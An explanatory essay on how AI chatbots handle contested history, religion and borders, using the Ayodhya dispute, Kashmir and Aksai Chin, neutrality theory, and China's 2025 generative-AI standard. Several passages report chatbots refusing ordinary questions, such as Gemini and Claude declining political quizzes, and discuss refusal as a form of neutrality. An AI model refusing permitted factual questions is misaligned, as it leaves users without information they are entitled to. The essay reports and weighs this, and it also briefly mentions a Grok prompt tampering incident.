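# Whose neutrality counts: AI models in countries that dispute their own history, religion and borders

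## What is in dispute, and what decides a chatbot's answer?

Many people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about things they once looked up in an encyclopedia. A chatbot's developer, the company that trains the underlying model and sets its default behaviour, is based in one country (the home country) and offers the chatbot in many others (the host countries). Most host countries have a period of history, a religious claim or a border that is disputed among their own institutions and groups or by their neighbours. The rival accounts are contested narratives. A user who asks about one gets either an answer that some of the parties will think slanted or a refusal, which leaves the user with nothing and may still favour one side.

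The usual demand that a chatbot be neutral is less clear than it sounds, because a single dispute tends to contain several kinds of question, and a fair way of handling one can be plainly wrong for another. A quarrel over a small plot of land in northern India shows this.

### The Ayodhya site

The disputed plot is in Ayodhya, a town in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, and measures about 1,500 square yards. Many Hindus revere it as the birthplace of Lord Ram, an incarnation of the god Vishnu. A mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood there from the sixteenth century, and Muslims trace it to Babur, the first Mughal emperor. Hindus and Muslims fought over the site in court for decades, until the Supreme Court of India decided who owned it in *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs Versus Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019).

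Start with the recorded event. On 6 December 1992 a crowd destroyed the mosque. ISAS (2019), the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, identifies the people responsible as volunteers of the Vishwa Hindu Parishad, a Hindu nationalist organisation. The judges wrote that the mosque's existence until that day "does not admit any contestation". Here neutrality asks for a flat statement. A chatbot that wrote "some say a mosque stood there" would be inventing a doubt. (Who planned the destruction is a further question, and a suit over land did not have to settle it.)

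Even so, the chatbot must choose its words. In a report on the anniversary protests in Ayodhya in 2026, the Hindi daily Amar Ujala called the date the day "the structure" was demolished. The Urdu newspaper Etemaad Daily, in *بابری مسجد کی شہادت کے 34 سال* (2026), described the same event as the mosque's "martyrdom". "Demolition of the mosque" is probably as close to a plain description as anyone will get, but some readers will see even that as taking sides.

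What lay beneath the mosque is a question of evidence, and the evidence is incomplete. The Allahabad High Court, which tried the case first, ordered the Archaeological Survey of India to dig. In August 2003 the Survey reported that it had traced 28 walls, 13 of them older than the mosque, including one about 50 metres long. It had also exposed 50 pillar bases, which it judged to be part of an arrangement of 17 rows of five. It concluded that a large twelfth-century structure, typical of temple architecture, lay under the mosque, and that the mosque's builders had used the old walls as a foundation. The Supreme Court accepted this on the civil standard of proof, which requires a claim to be more probable than not.

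The judges then noted that the Survey had not found that the building was a temple to Ram. Nor had it said why the building fell, or whether anyone pulled it down to make way for the mosque, though the High Court had wanted an answer to that question. No evidence covers the four centuries between the earlier building and the mosque. Supriya Verma, an archaeologist who testified for the Muslim side, agreed that there was an earlier structure but thought that the finds might come from a palace, or from a Buddhist, Jain or Islamic building. The judges rejected one exhibit, a badly broken sculpture that the Survey had labelled a "divine couple". They were also inconsistent about whether the mosque reused material from the earlier structure. In one place they wrote that it did, and some 300 pages later they wrote that the Survey had reached no such conclusion beyond the foundations.

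So a neutral answer about the archaeology has to include a degree of confidence and the limits of the evidence. The evidence doesn't show that Babur destroyed a temple to build the mosque, and it goes against the Muslim litigants' original claim that the mosque stood on vacant land.

On 9 November 2019 five judges unanimously awarded the site to a trust for the building of a temple. They also ordered the authorities to give the Sunni Central Waqf Board, the Muslim body in the suit, five acres in Ayodhya for a mosque. The land was restitution for the 1992 demolition, which the judges called an "egregious violation of the rule of law". They decided ownership on possession. Hindus had held the outer courtyard without interruption, while the Muslim side could not show that it had held the inner one exclusively before 1857. The judges did not accept an earlier temple on the site or Ram's birth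 there as a ground of ownership, though the ruling is easy to misreport that way. Belief mattered indirectly, because they treated it as an indication of where people had worshipped, and worship as a basis for claiming possession.

To be neutral about a ruling, a chatbot has to state the decision and its reasons accurately, and treat whether the judges were right as a separate question. Indians still disagree about whether the Ayodhya judgment was right. The India Forum's *The Ayodhya Verdict Dissected* (2020) found as much criticism of the judgment as praise, and reported that the court dismissed 18 petitions for review within five weeks. The Indian magazine Frontline reported that most supporters took the absence of street protests as proof of the judgment's legitimacy, while several critics saw in it a "chilling message" to minorities.

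India's Supreme Court declined to say whether Ram was born at the disputed site in Ayodhya. It asked whether the worshippers held the belief sincerely, found that they did, and left the truth of the belief "beyond ken of judicial inquiry". A chatbot can do the same by attributing the claim, saying that many Hindus believe Ram was born there. But a devout reader may hear "believe" as a polite denial, and will certainly hear "mythical" as one.

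Attributing a belief to the people who hold it also does not settle the factual claims that come with it. Zafaryab Jilani, counsel for the Waqf Board, did not dispute that Hindus believe Ram was born in Ayodhya. He argued that the scriptures do not mention this site, and that after 1855 worshippers had treated a platform in the outer courtyard as the birthplace. The High Court agreed that the texts name no particular place in the town, though Hindu witnesses said that one of them, the Skanda Purana, gives directions to the spot. A chatbot can answer a question about what the texts contain without judging the belief itself. Sometimes a religious belief and a factual claim concern the same event. The judges found that fifty or sixty people placed idols under the mosque's central dome on a night in December 1949, but one ninety-year-old witness, according to opposing counsel's summary of his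 testimony, said an idol had appeared there miraculously.

The remaining dispute is moral. Asaduddin Owaisi, a member of parliament who leads a Muslim party, called 6 December 1992 a dark day that weakened the Constitution, as webindia123 reported in *Dark day in Indian history* (2026). Hindu groups have marked the same date as Shaurya Diwas, a day of valour. A chatbot can simply report who holds which view, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it should stop there when the act was the illegal destruction of a place of worship.

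But some questions that sound moral are factual, such as whether Muslims still mourn on the anniversary. In IANS's *Iqbal Ansari says Muslims accepted SC's Babri Masjid verdict* (2026), Ansari, a former litigant for the mosque, said on the anniversary that Muslims used to observe the date as Black Day, but that the custom had "completely ended" since the verdict. Etemaad Daily reported the same day that Muslims were observing Black Day across India, with special prayers in Hyderabad. These claims can be checked, so a chatbot has no reason to settle on an answer halfway between them.

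Separating event, evidence, ruling, faith and judgement removes much of the confusion, but not all of it. Some believers would class the birthplace as an event and resent seeing it classed as anything else. An answer can also be accurate in everything it says and still favour one side through what it omits. Mentioning the temple remains and the award of the land without saying that the demolition was illegal favours one side, while mentioning the demolition without the remains favours the other.

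### Whose accounts differ

India has no single view of Ayodhya, and neither do Muslims. A country's government, courts, legislature, civil society and minorities may offer rival accounts of its past, as may neighbouring states, and these parties do not divide into two sides.

The courts disagreed. In 2010 the High Court voted two to one to split the site three ways, but the Supreme Court called that solution legally unsustainable. Parliament had passed a law in 1991 that froze the religious character of most other places of worship as it stood at independence, and petitioners are now asking the Supreme Court to strike it down. The government of Uttar Pradesh told the judges that it claimed no interest in the land, but the president of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party visited the new temple on the 2026 anniversary, as Outlook India reported in *34 Years After Babri Demolition, Temple Politics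 Still Defines Ayodhya And Mathura*. On the same day, police stopped about 100 volunteers heading to a disputed site in Mathura, where litigation over a mosque is still pending.

Civil society here includes the Vishwa Hindu Parishad, newspapers that use different words for the event, and the historians and archaeologists who testified for each side. The minority is also divided. Owaisi wants the country to remember the date as a wound to the Constitution, while Ansari sees no need to revisit it. When Pakistan commented around the anniversary, India's foreign ministry rejected the remarks as "unwarranted and motivated" and called the matter entirely internal, according to Outlook India's *India Rejects Pakistan Babri Masjid Remarks*. That exchange was partly about who may speak on the subject at all, and a developer in a third country has no obvious way to avoid that question.

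### Where an answer takes shape

The chatbot's answer results from a chain of earlier choices, most of them the developer's, and none of these parties writes the answer directly. Marc Faddoul, director of AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, divided the chain into five layers in a March 2026 opinion article in the Taipei Times. He illustrates the layers with cases but does not measure them, so his list shows where someone could intervene but not how often anyone does.

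The first layer is the training text. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and the developer decides what to include and how much weight to give it. If the collection held many Hindi reports about a "structure" and few Urdu ones about a "martyrdom", the model would probably lean towards "structure". Faddoul gives the example of Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. According to Faddoul, it is meant to be an "anti-woke" alternative to Wikipedia that supplies training data for Musk's chatbot Grok. A business customer, meaning a firm that builds its own product on a developer's model, cannot change the training text, but a government can influence it indirectly through what it publishes and what it allows others to publish. Users are very unlikely to notice when an account is missing from the collection, because nothing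 in the answer shows that it was left out.

After that stage, a model can produce text, but unpredictably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Human reviewers rate sample answers, or another AI model marks them against a written set of principles, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. Much of a model's manner comes from this training, including when it hedges, attributes a claim or declines to answer. If the reviewers' guidelines treat Ram's birthplace as a matter of belief, the model will learn to write "Hindus believe". Business customers can often add some training of their own, and anyone with the skill and the hardware can retrain a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) are free to download. Governments can influence post-training through legal duties or quieter pressure. Developers may also change it on their own initiative when the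 politics change. According to Taipei Times, Apple revised its training instructions after Donald Trump's second inauguration to avoid labelling his supporters "radical" or "extreme". Users may well notice that a model repeats the same careful phrase, but they can't see the reason for it.

System prompts are much cheaper to change. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, and a new one takes effect without retraining. The developer writes the prompt for its own app, but business customers usually write their own, so a news site and a temple trust could offer the same model with opposite instructions about what to call the events of 1992. A government could require particular wording, or write the prompt itself as a customer. Some developers publish their prompts. Anthropic has done so for Claude, and Grok's published prompt told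 the model not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. But these prompts cover only the developers' own apps, and people using another company's product normally can't see its prompt. Users may notice a clumsy change, as they did in May 2025 when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa out of context, which the company blamed on an unauthorised modification. A well-made instruction to prefer one word over another would have drawn little attention.

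Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. A retrieval system picks a few pages and feeds them to the model along with the question, and the choice of pages can decide the answer. For example, sources differ on the size of the disputed site. The Supreme Court's judgment gives 1,500 square yards, while ISAS, summarising the same judgment, gives 2.77 acres, about nine times as much. A chatbot that retrieved only one of them would report its figure with no sign that the sources disagree. The developer and its search supplier control the ranking, a business customer can confine the search to its own documents, and a government can have pages blocked or taken down. Users can inspect this layer most easily, since chatbots often list the pages they used, though not the ones they passed over.

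The last step is the output filter, separate software that checks a finished answer and blocks or replaces it before the user sees it. Similar filters screen questions before they reach the model. Developers have ordinary reasons for using filters, such as blocking instructions for making a bomb, but filters can also remove a political subject altogether. Faddoul writes that Chinese chatbots' filters do this to every reference to the Tiananmen Square massacre. The developer runs the filter, a business customer may add another, and a government can order either of them to filter a topic. Users can detect a crude filter when a stock message replaces the answer or half a reply vanishes from the screen, but they cannot see when a filter has only rewritten a sentence.

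A user whose question about Ayodhya is refused cannot tell what caused the refusal, because post-training, the system prompt and a filter can all produce much the same apology. If the model's weights are public, researchers can run it on their own machines without a system prompt, web search or filter, and any slant that remains must come from the training text or post-training. With a closed chatbot, they can only ask it questions and infer the cause from the pattern of its replies.

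## What can "neutral" mean when the parties disagree?

Researchers who test a closed chatbot for slant need some idea of what an unslanted answer would look like. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that neutrality has no widely accepted definition. People who ask for a neutral chatbot may mean at least six different things.

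Neutrality can mean refusing to answer, since a chatbot that gives no answer cannot give a slanted one. It can also mean giving each side equal space, as in a televised debate. Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, each view gets space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. The chatbot could instead repeat the official position of the host country or of an international body such as the United Nations. Or it could describe who claims what without endorsing any of the claims.

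### Where is India's northern border?

India and Pakistan both claim Jammu and Kashmir, and each administers part of it, as ThePrint explained during a row over maps in September 2026. The Line of Control separates the two parts. Further east, China holds Aksai Chin, a thinly populated region that India counts as part of Ladakh.

India and Pakistan argued over how maps should show Kashmir after the UN General Assembly backed maps that show the continents at their true relative sizes. India voted in favour, but two days later its foreign ministry added that Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh "must be depicted in accordance with India's official map", according to the state broadcaster's *India votes in favour of UN resolution on equal-area world map* (News On AIR, 2026). Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) replied that only the UN's maps, which show the territory as disputed, reflect its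 legal status, and that Kashmiris should decide its future in a plebiscite. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Remarks on the Indian Government's Announcement* (2019), China's foreign ministry had already accused India of absorbing Chinese territory into Ladakh. According to *China's Administrative Changes in Aksai Chin Pose Long-Term Challenges for India* (Kumar and Jacob, 2026), China has since tightened its hold there by announcing a new county, Cenling, on 26 March 2026, and India dismissed the name as "fictitious".

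Suppose a user in India asks a chatbot where the country's northern border is. Each meaning of "neutral" produces a different short answer.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about disputed borders." |
| Equal space | "India says its border encloses all of Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh. Pakistan says Jammu and Kashmir is disputed and its people should vote on its future. China says Aksai Chin is Chinese territory." |
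| Due weight | "India and its neighbours do not agree on the border. In practice Indian control ends at the Line of Control with Pakistan in Kashmir, and at the Line of Actual Control with China, which holds Aksai Chin. India claims the land beyond both lines." |
| Host country's official position | "The border runs along the outer edge of Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh. All of Kashmir and Aksai Chin lie inside India." |
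| International body's position | "A dotted line marks the approximate Line of Control in Jammu and Kashmir, whose final status the parties have not agreed. At Aksai Chin the UN map shows an Indian line and a Chinese line." |
| Who claims what | "India claims all of Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh, including Aksai Chin. Pakistan disputes India's claim to Jammu and Kashmir and administers part of it. China claims and administers Aksai Chin." |

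Refusing to say where a border lies would annoy everyone a little, including a pupil who has to label a map. Refusing makes more sense when a user asks for the model's own opinion. In 2025, Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. Google's Gemini declined to answer however often the testers insisted, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often declined, while most of the others answered after being pressed once or twice. But a user who asks where a border lies isn't asking for the model's opinion, and without an answer will use whatever map is at hand.

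India's government would object to equal space because it puts a position the government calls non-negotiable on a level with two it rejects. Kashmiris could also object, because whoever designed the answer decided that the sides were states, so it gives three states a sentence each and the people who live in Kashmir none.

India has already objected to something like the due-weight answer. In November 2020 it used a law that lets the government block online information to order Wikipedia to remove a map showing Aksai Chin as part of China, according to Scroll.in's *India orders Wikipedia to remove map showing Aksai Chin in China*. Pakistan might complain that the due-weight answer treats a ceasefire line as a border.

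The official Indian answer would satisfy the Indian government, and India's law on maps gives developers another reason to use it. An elected government can also argue that it has more right to speak for the country than a foreign company. But a chatbot that gives the host government's answer will describe a different border in each country. In Pakistan it would describe an illegal Indian occupation, and in China it would say that Aksai Chin is Chinese. Google Maps already changes its borders with the user's country, as Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025).

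India's neighbours do not accept that it can settle the matter domestically. South China Morning Post's *China rules Ladakh court judgment 'irrelevant' to its border dispute with India* reports that when India's Supreme Court upheld Ladakh's separate status in December 2023, China's foreign ministry responded that a domestic verdict changed nothing. Governments are not always consistent, either. In 2017 an Indian news site found a map in an Indian state textbook that placed Aksai Chin in China, and the map later disappeared from the online edition, according to The Quint's *Online Version of Map Showing Aksai Chin in China Deleted by NCERT*.

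Following the UN would please Pakistan and anger many Indians. The Hitavada, an Indian newspaper, called the UN's latest *Map of the World* (2026) a "misrepresentation". The map also gives a chatbot less guidance than it seems to. In a standard note on its maps, the UN disclaims any opinion on the legal status of a territory, yet Pakistan's ministry reads a legal judgement into them. And the new map has a note on the dotted line in Kashmir but none on the two lines at Aksai Chin, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Map Sparks Row Over Arunachal, Aksai Chin Claim Lines* (2026), so the chatbot would have to explain those lines itself.

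Describing who claims what probably comes closest to an answer that all three governments could accept, since each would recognise its own claim. India would still object that reporting a rival claim makes a settled matter look open. Wording is also a problem, since Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes of "illegally occupied" Kashmir, and Kumar and Jacob write of "Pakistan-occupied Indian territory". "Administers" is useful mainly because it is blander than either. The choice of disputes matters too. The Daily Star reported that India also claims the Shaksgam valley, which China holds under a 1963 agreement with Pakistan that India calls illegal. None of the six answers mentions the valley.

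It is also easy to attribute one side's claim and state the other's as fact, as in "India claims Aksai Chin, which is part of Xinjiang." *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which turns interviews with senior experts into rules for grading AI answers, counts uneven attribution as a failure. The rules set different standards for different requests, because a user who asks for one side's best argument should be treated differently from a user who asks a factual question. So far, the rules cover only left and right in American politics.

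Attribution can become another way to avoid answering. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) warns against "verdict avoidance", meaning long answers that list facts about both sides but never assess them. On the border, the chatbot should therefore at least say who controls what, since a traveller needs to know this and none of the three governments seriously disputes it.

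### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

People disagree about what is neutral partly because they judge it by two tests. Some look at why the speaker chose the words, and others at how the words affect the people who hear them. Political philosophers have argued about both tests for decades, mostly when asking whether a government can be neutral among its citizens' ideas of a good life, which they call conceptions of the good.

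*Liberal Neutrality* (2012), by Alan Patten, distinguishes neutrality of justification from neutrality of effect. A state breaks neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. It breaks neutrality of effect when a policy makes one conception more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the difference. The American philosopher John Rawls favoured something close to neutrality of justification. He wrote that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing *intended* to favour one comprehensive view of life over another, and he thought neutrality of effect impracticable. Joseph Raz rejected neutrality as a political ideal, but thought that anyone who wants it has to care about effects.

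Each test has an awkward result. Suppose legislators give the majority religion a privileged status to strengthen the state's authority, and have no view on whether the religion is true. Their reason is neutral in the required sense, yet most people would call the policy plainly partial. The policy fails the test of neutral effect, but so does nearly every other policy. Even freedom of religion fails it, because unpopular ways of life lose followers once people are allowed to leave them.

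The same thing happens with chatbots. A developer might use the UN's map in every country because one map is cheap to maintain. That reason has nothing to do with who is right about Kashmir, so the choice passes the test of justification. But it helps Pakistan, which endorses the UN's maps, and hurts India, so it fails the test of effect. Conversely, a developer that believes in China's claim might tell its model to promote it, and the model might do so too clumsily to change any reader's mind. The answer would have no uneven effect, but the decision behind it would fail the test of justification.

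Effect is a particularly bad target for training. Stray imagines a developer that adjusts a model until conversations with it no longer shift anyone's vote. Such a model would stop people from changing their minds, and it might hide facts or lie to do so. Someone who believes that India controls Aksai Chin should change their mind after asking a chatbot, because China controls it. A shift in opinion is still worth investigating, because an omission in the answer may have caused it.

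Patten proposes a third test, neutrality of treatment, which looks at what the state gives each side. His example is a public field that any group may book. The rule treats softball and cricket players the same, even though softball players gain far more because too few people want to play cricket to make up a team. For a chatbot, the obvious equivalent is to give each side equal space. This test is easier to check than the other two, because anyone can inspect the answer, whereas outsiders can't see a developer's reasons and can't easily measure effects. But an explanation is harder to share out equally than a field or a sum of money, because two paragraphs of the same length can differ in tone and in the quality of their arguments, and one has to come first.

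None of this transfers perfectly, because the philosophers were writing about governments, which can coerce people, and about ways of life. A border dispute also involves treaties, history and troops.

### Is any answer more neutral than another?

If every test gives awkward results, neutrality may be impossible. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for this view. It defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no model can achieve it, for theoretical and technical reasons.

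The theoretical argument is that any response to a political topic takes some position, and that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. The political spectrum has no neutral midpoint, because a moderate view is also a view. Staying silent tends to favour the stronger side. Nobody can check whether an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. On the technical side, people with biases write the training text and rate the sample answers. A model's output also varies, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a biased reply.

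Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They propose eight approximations. Four concern a single answer:

- refusal;
- avoidance, where the model offers related information without answering the question;
- "reasonable pluralism", where it presents all reasonable viewpoints;
- output transparency, where it labels its own bias.

Three of the approximations concern a whole system. "Uniform neutrality" means treating every user the same, wherever they live. "Reflective neutrality" means mirroring each user's own leanings. System transparency means publishing the model's known biases, for instance on a "political nutrition label" with separate versions for different countries and languages. The last approximation, neutrality through diversity, relies on a market of models with different slants. Applied to countries, uniform neutrality would be a global standard and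 reflective neutrality would come close to localization, so "neutrality" can refer to two opposite policies.

The researchers rate each approximation for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none passes on all five. Refusal, for example, is clear and fair but useless to the person asking. Pluralism is informative, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Uniform neutrality rates best, failing only on user control. But these ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they admit that uniform answers can all be slanted the same way.

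The argument doesn't show that no answer is more neutral than another, and Fisher and colleagues don't say it does. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But people who cite the title often want the stronger conclusion, so it is worth checking whether the premises support it.

If refusing to answer favours the stronger side, then some other response would be more neutral, so the claim about silence counts against the view that neutrality is impossible. The lack of a midpoint is real but irrelevant, since a chatbot that reports three claims to Kashmir is not proposing to draw the border halfway between them. Patten accepts that the values behind neutrality are not themselves neutral. He suggests that the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral in that quarrel. The Routledge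 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* contains a similar point, that a neutrality principle based on equality or autonomy cannot demand neutrality about all values, so the ideal is limited but still has content.

Neutrality is hard to verify because intentions are hidden and effects are uncertain, but some texts are still more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues themselves relied on such differences when they counted biased answers from several models of the time. On political opinion questions, DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21% of its answers and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in over 99%.

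Every flat map of the world distorts something, yet the UN resolution of September 2026 could still favour maps that get relative sizes right. Those maps are better in one respect and may be worse in others. Calling one answer "more neutral" than another likewise requires saying in what respect, and two answers that do well in different respects may have no clear ranking.

For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on policy issues such as abortion and gun control. Each participant then rated four AI answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each answer has an average approval score from each side, *s*₁ and *s*₂, from 0 to 1. An answer doesn't qualify as the most neutral if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. Without this rule, an answer that everybody hates could qualify,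 because it has no gap between its scores. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.72 with the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 with the more conservative side. When the researchers had the same model write one short paragraph for each side, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. Answers written for only one side produced gaps of more than 0.25. Ordinary answers from xAI's Grok were about as even as GPT's two-paragraph answers, at 0.61 and 0.60, but both sides liked them less. So people who disagree about an issue can agree to a fair extent on which answers are even-handed, which is evidence against the idea that all answers are equally partisan.

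It would be a mistake to rely on this too heavily, because approval does not measure accuracy and some participants objected to balance itself. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservative approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one written from their own side. A study of the Kashmir question would also have to decide whether to count Kashmiris separately from India, Pakistan and China. Stray guessed that even the best available answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side.

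### False balance and due weight

Equal space did well in that study partly because the researchers chose issues that depend on values. It does much worse when the evidence favours one side. Giving a weak claim the same space as a strong one makes them look equally credible, which critics call false balance or "both-sidesism". A chatbot would mislead its user if it gave equal space to the idea that India governs Aksai Chin, or if it treated the existence of the Babri Masjid as a matter of opinion.

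Models do make this mistake. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers, although the researchers thought a direct answer was right. In the United States, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters from 1949 to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay in the freesystems newsletter, critics complained of false equivalence, and many people believe that stations responded by avoiding controversy.

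The usual answer is due weight, which means representing significant views in proportion to their standing in reliable sources. Editors should do this under the current version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, whereas the original version called for text that both supporters and opponents of an idea could accept. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias by AI models, breaks the principle into eight requirements, including that an article should not exaggerate fringe views or state seriously contested assertions as facts. By that standard, a chatbot can state as fact that China controls Aksai Chin and attribute the claims of ownership to those who make them. OpenAI's rule that its models should be objective by default has a similar aim, though Stray considers "objectivity" too vague to train on.

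But someone has to decide which sources are reliable, and a country with many universities, newspapers and official spokespeople will supply more of them than a Kashmiri village. Larry Sanger objects that due weight favours whoever publishes most, even though he co-founded Wikipedia and drafted an early version of the policy. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that the words "significant" and "reliable" settle the outcome before anyone starts writing. Hindus have complained to him that Wikipedia blacklists OpIndia and Swarajya, two outlets that take their side, though he says he can't confirm the wider charge of unfairness without deep study. He wants to restore the 2002 rule, which barred articles from even insinuating that one side of a dispute was correct.

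Sanger's solution is weaker than his criticism. He accepts that there are many cranks and that no encyclopedia can include every view, so his rule also needs a cut-off, which people will dispute too. His better point is that neutrality is always relative to some range of opinions. He writes that an encyclopedia of American politics can take a constitutional right to own guns for granted, but that doing so would look strange in a British one. By the same logic, an answer that fairly weighs the English-language sources on Kashmir may still seem lopsided to someone who reads Urdu, Hindi or Chinese.

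Due weight can answer some of this criticism. Editors can look for sources in the languages of all the parties, and they can treat a partisan outlet as good evidence of what its side believes even if they don't trust it on the facts. They can also avoid counting repetition as support. In September 2026 The Wire, ThePrint and News On AIR all carried the same statement from India's foreign ministry, which a careful editor would count as one source. No editor makes these judgments while a language model learns to predict text. Unless the developer removes the duplicates, a sentence that a hundred newspapers copied from one press release will probably influence the model more than a sentence that one historian spent a year checking.

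## What does China require a model to say and to refuse?

The Chinese government limits which sources developers may use to train chatbots offered in China and which answers those chatbots may give. Many of the limits are numerical, including a maximum share of unlawful material in each source of training text, a minimum size for the list of sensitive keywords, and a pass mark for the model's answers. A chatbot can fail by producing forbidden content or by refusing to answer too often, including on questions about Chinese history and geography.

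### The 2023 rules

The main duties come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory that only tests a model privately. The duties fall on the "provider", whoever offers the service, which may be the developer or a business customer. A foreign company offering a chatbot in China would have the same duties as a Chinese one.

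Article 4 requires providers to keep content in line with "socialist core values", according to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. These are twelve official ideals, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Other parts of the article would look ordinary in most countries, such as the requirements to respect other people's reputation and privacy and to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable.

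Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of the service with the regulator. A general-purpose chatbot almost certainly counts as such a service. The regulator expects both steps before a public launch, so officials can examine a chatbot before ordinary users see it.

An instruction to uphold patriotism and harmony gives engineers very little guidance. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns it into requirements a company can test. Two state standards bodies issued the standard in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, in 2026.

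The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, not compulsory. But its introduction describes it as support for filing, registration and testing, so a provider that ignored it would risk its registration. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard they are now tested against, along with several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

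### Thirty-one risks

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Eight come under "socialist core values":

- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system;
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image;
- incitement of separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability;
- promotion of terrorism or extremism;
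- promotion of ethnic hatred;
- promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography;
- false and harmful information;
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit.

Nine more concern discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief or gender. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply only to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

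Most of this list is uncontroversial, such as the ban on promoting terrorism, but the same heading also covers harm to the national image. The list names no event, place or person, so a provider has to decide whether an answer about Tibet or Taiwan undermines national unity. It also makes no exception for true statements. False information is a separate item, which suggests that an accurate account of the famine after the Great Leap Forward could still count as harming the national image.

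### From training text to filter

The standard sets requirements for most of the layers that shape an answer, starting with the training text. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, the provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider must not collect from that source. That phrase mainly covers the first 29 risks, which are all except inaccuracy and unreliability. The provider must repeat the check after collection, with the same limit.

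If a developer samples 1,000 pages from a news site and finds forbidden material on 60 of them (6%), it must leave out the whole site, including the 940 acceptable pages. An encyclopedia with 60 such pages among 100,000 (0.06%) would pass, though the developer would still have to filter those pages out. The rule is therefore most likely to exclude sources that specialise in politics or recent history, such as an exile newspaper.

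The appendix on test methods requires another check after filtering. People read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96% must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can include up to 160 bad items. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be clean. A provider that uses foreign text must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, though the standard sets no ratio. CSET notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

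During post-training, the provider must treat safety as one of the main measures of a good answer. The people who label example answers need training in the relevant laws and must pass an assessment before they start. Every label that concerns safety needs approval from at least one reviewer, while ordinary labels need only a spot check of each batch.

The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries and is updated weekly. It needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight "core values" risks and at least 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks. Those minimums total 2,500, leaving the provider to choose the other 7,500. Providers can use keywords to filter training text and spot forbidden questions, and they must suspend users who keep entering such questions. Keywords are a crude tool because "Tiananmen" appears in tourist guides as well as in accounts of 1989.

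At least 90% of the model's output must be free of all 31 risks, and a note defines this output as what the model produces directly, before any further processing. A developer therefore can't pass just by filtering the model's finished answers. It has to build the restrictions into the model itself, so people abroad who download the model may get them too.

To measure the 90%, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000. The bank must cover every language the service supports, so a chatbot that answers in English needs English questions too.

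### The questions a model must answer

The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out unlawful content, but "all other questions shall be answered". Without the second requirement, a developer could score well on the test by training its model to decline anything political, because a refusal contains no separatist content.

The test methods therefore call for two more banks, of at least 500 questions each. One holds questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks.

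The other bank holds questions that the model should *not* refuse. It must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects: China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The bank for a specialized model may omit subjects outside the model's field, but the model must then refuse questions about them.

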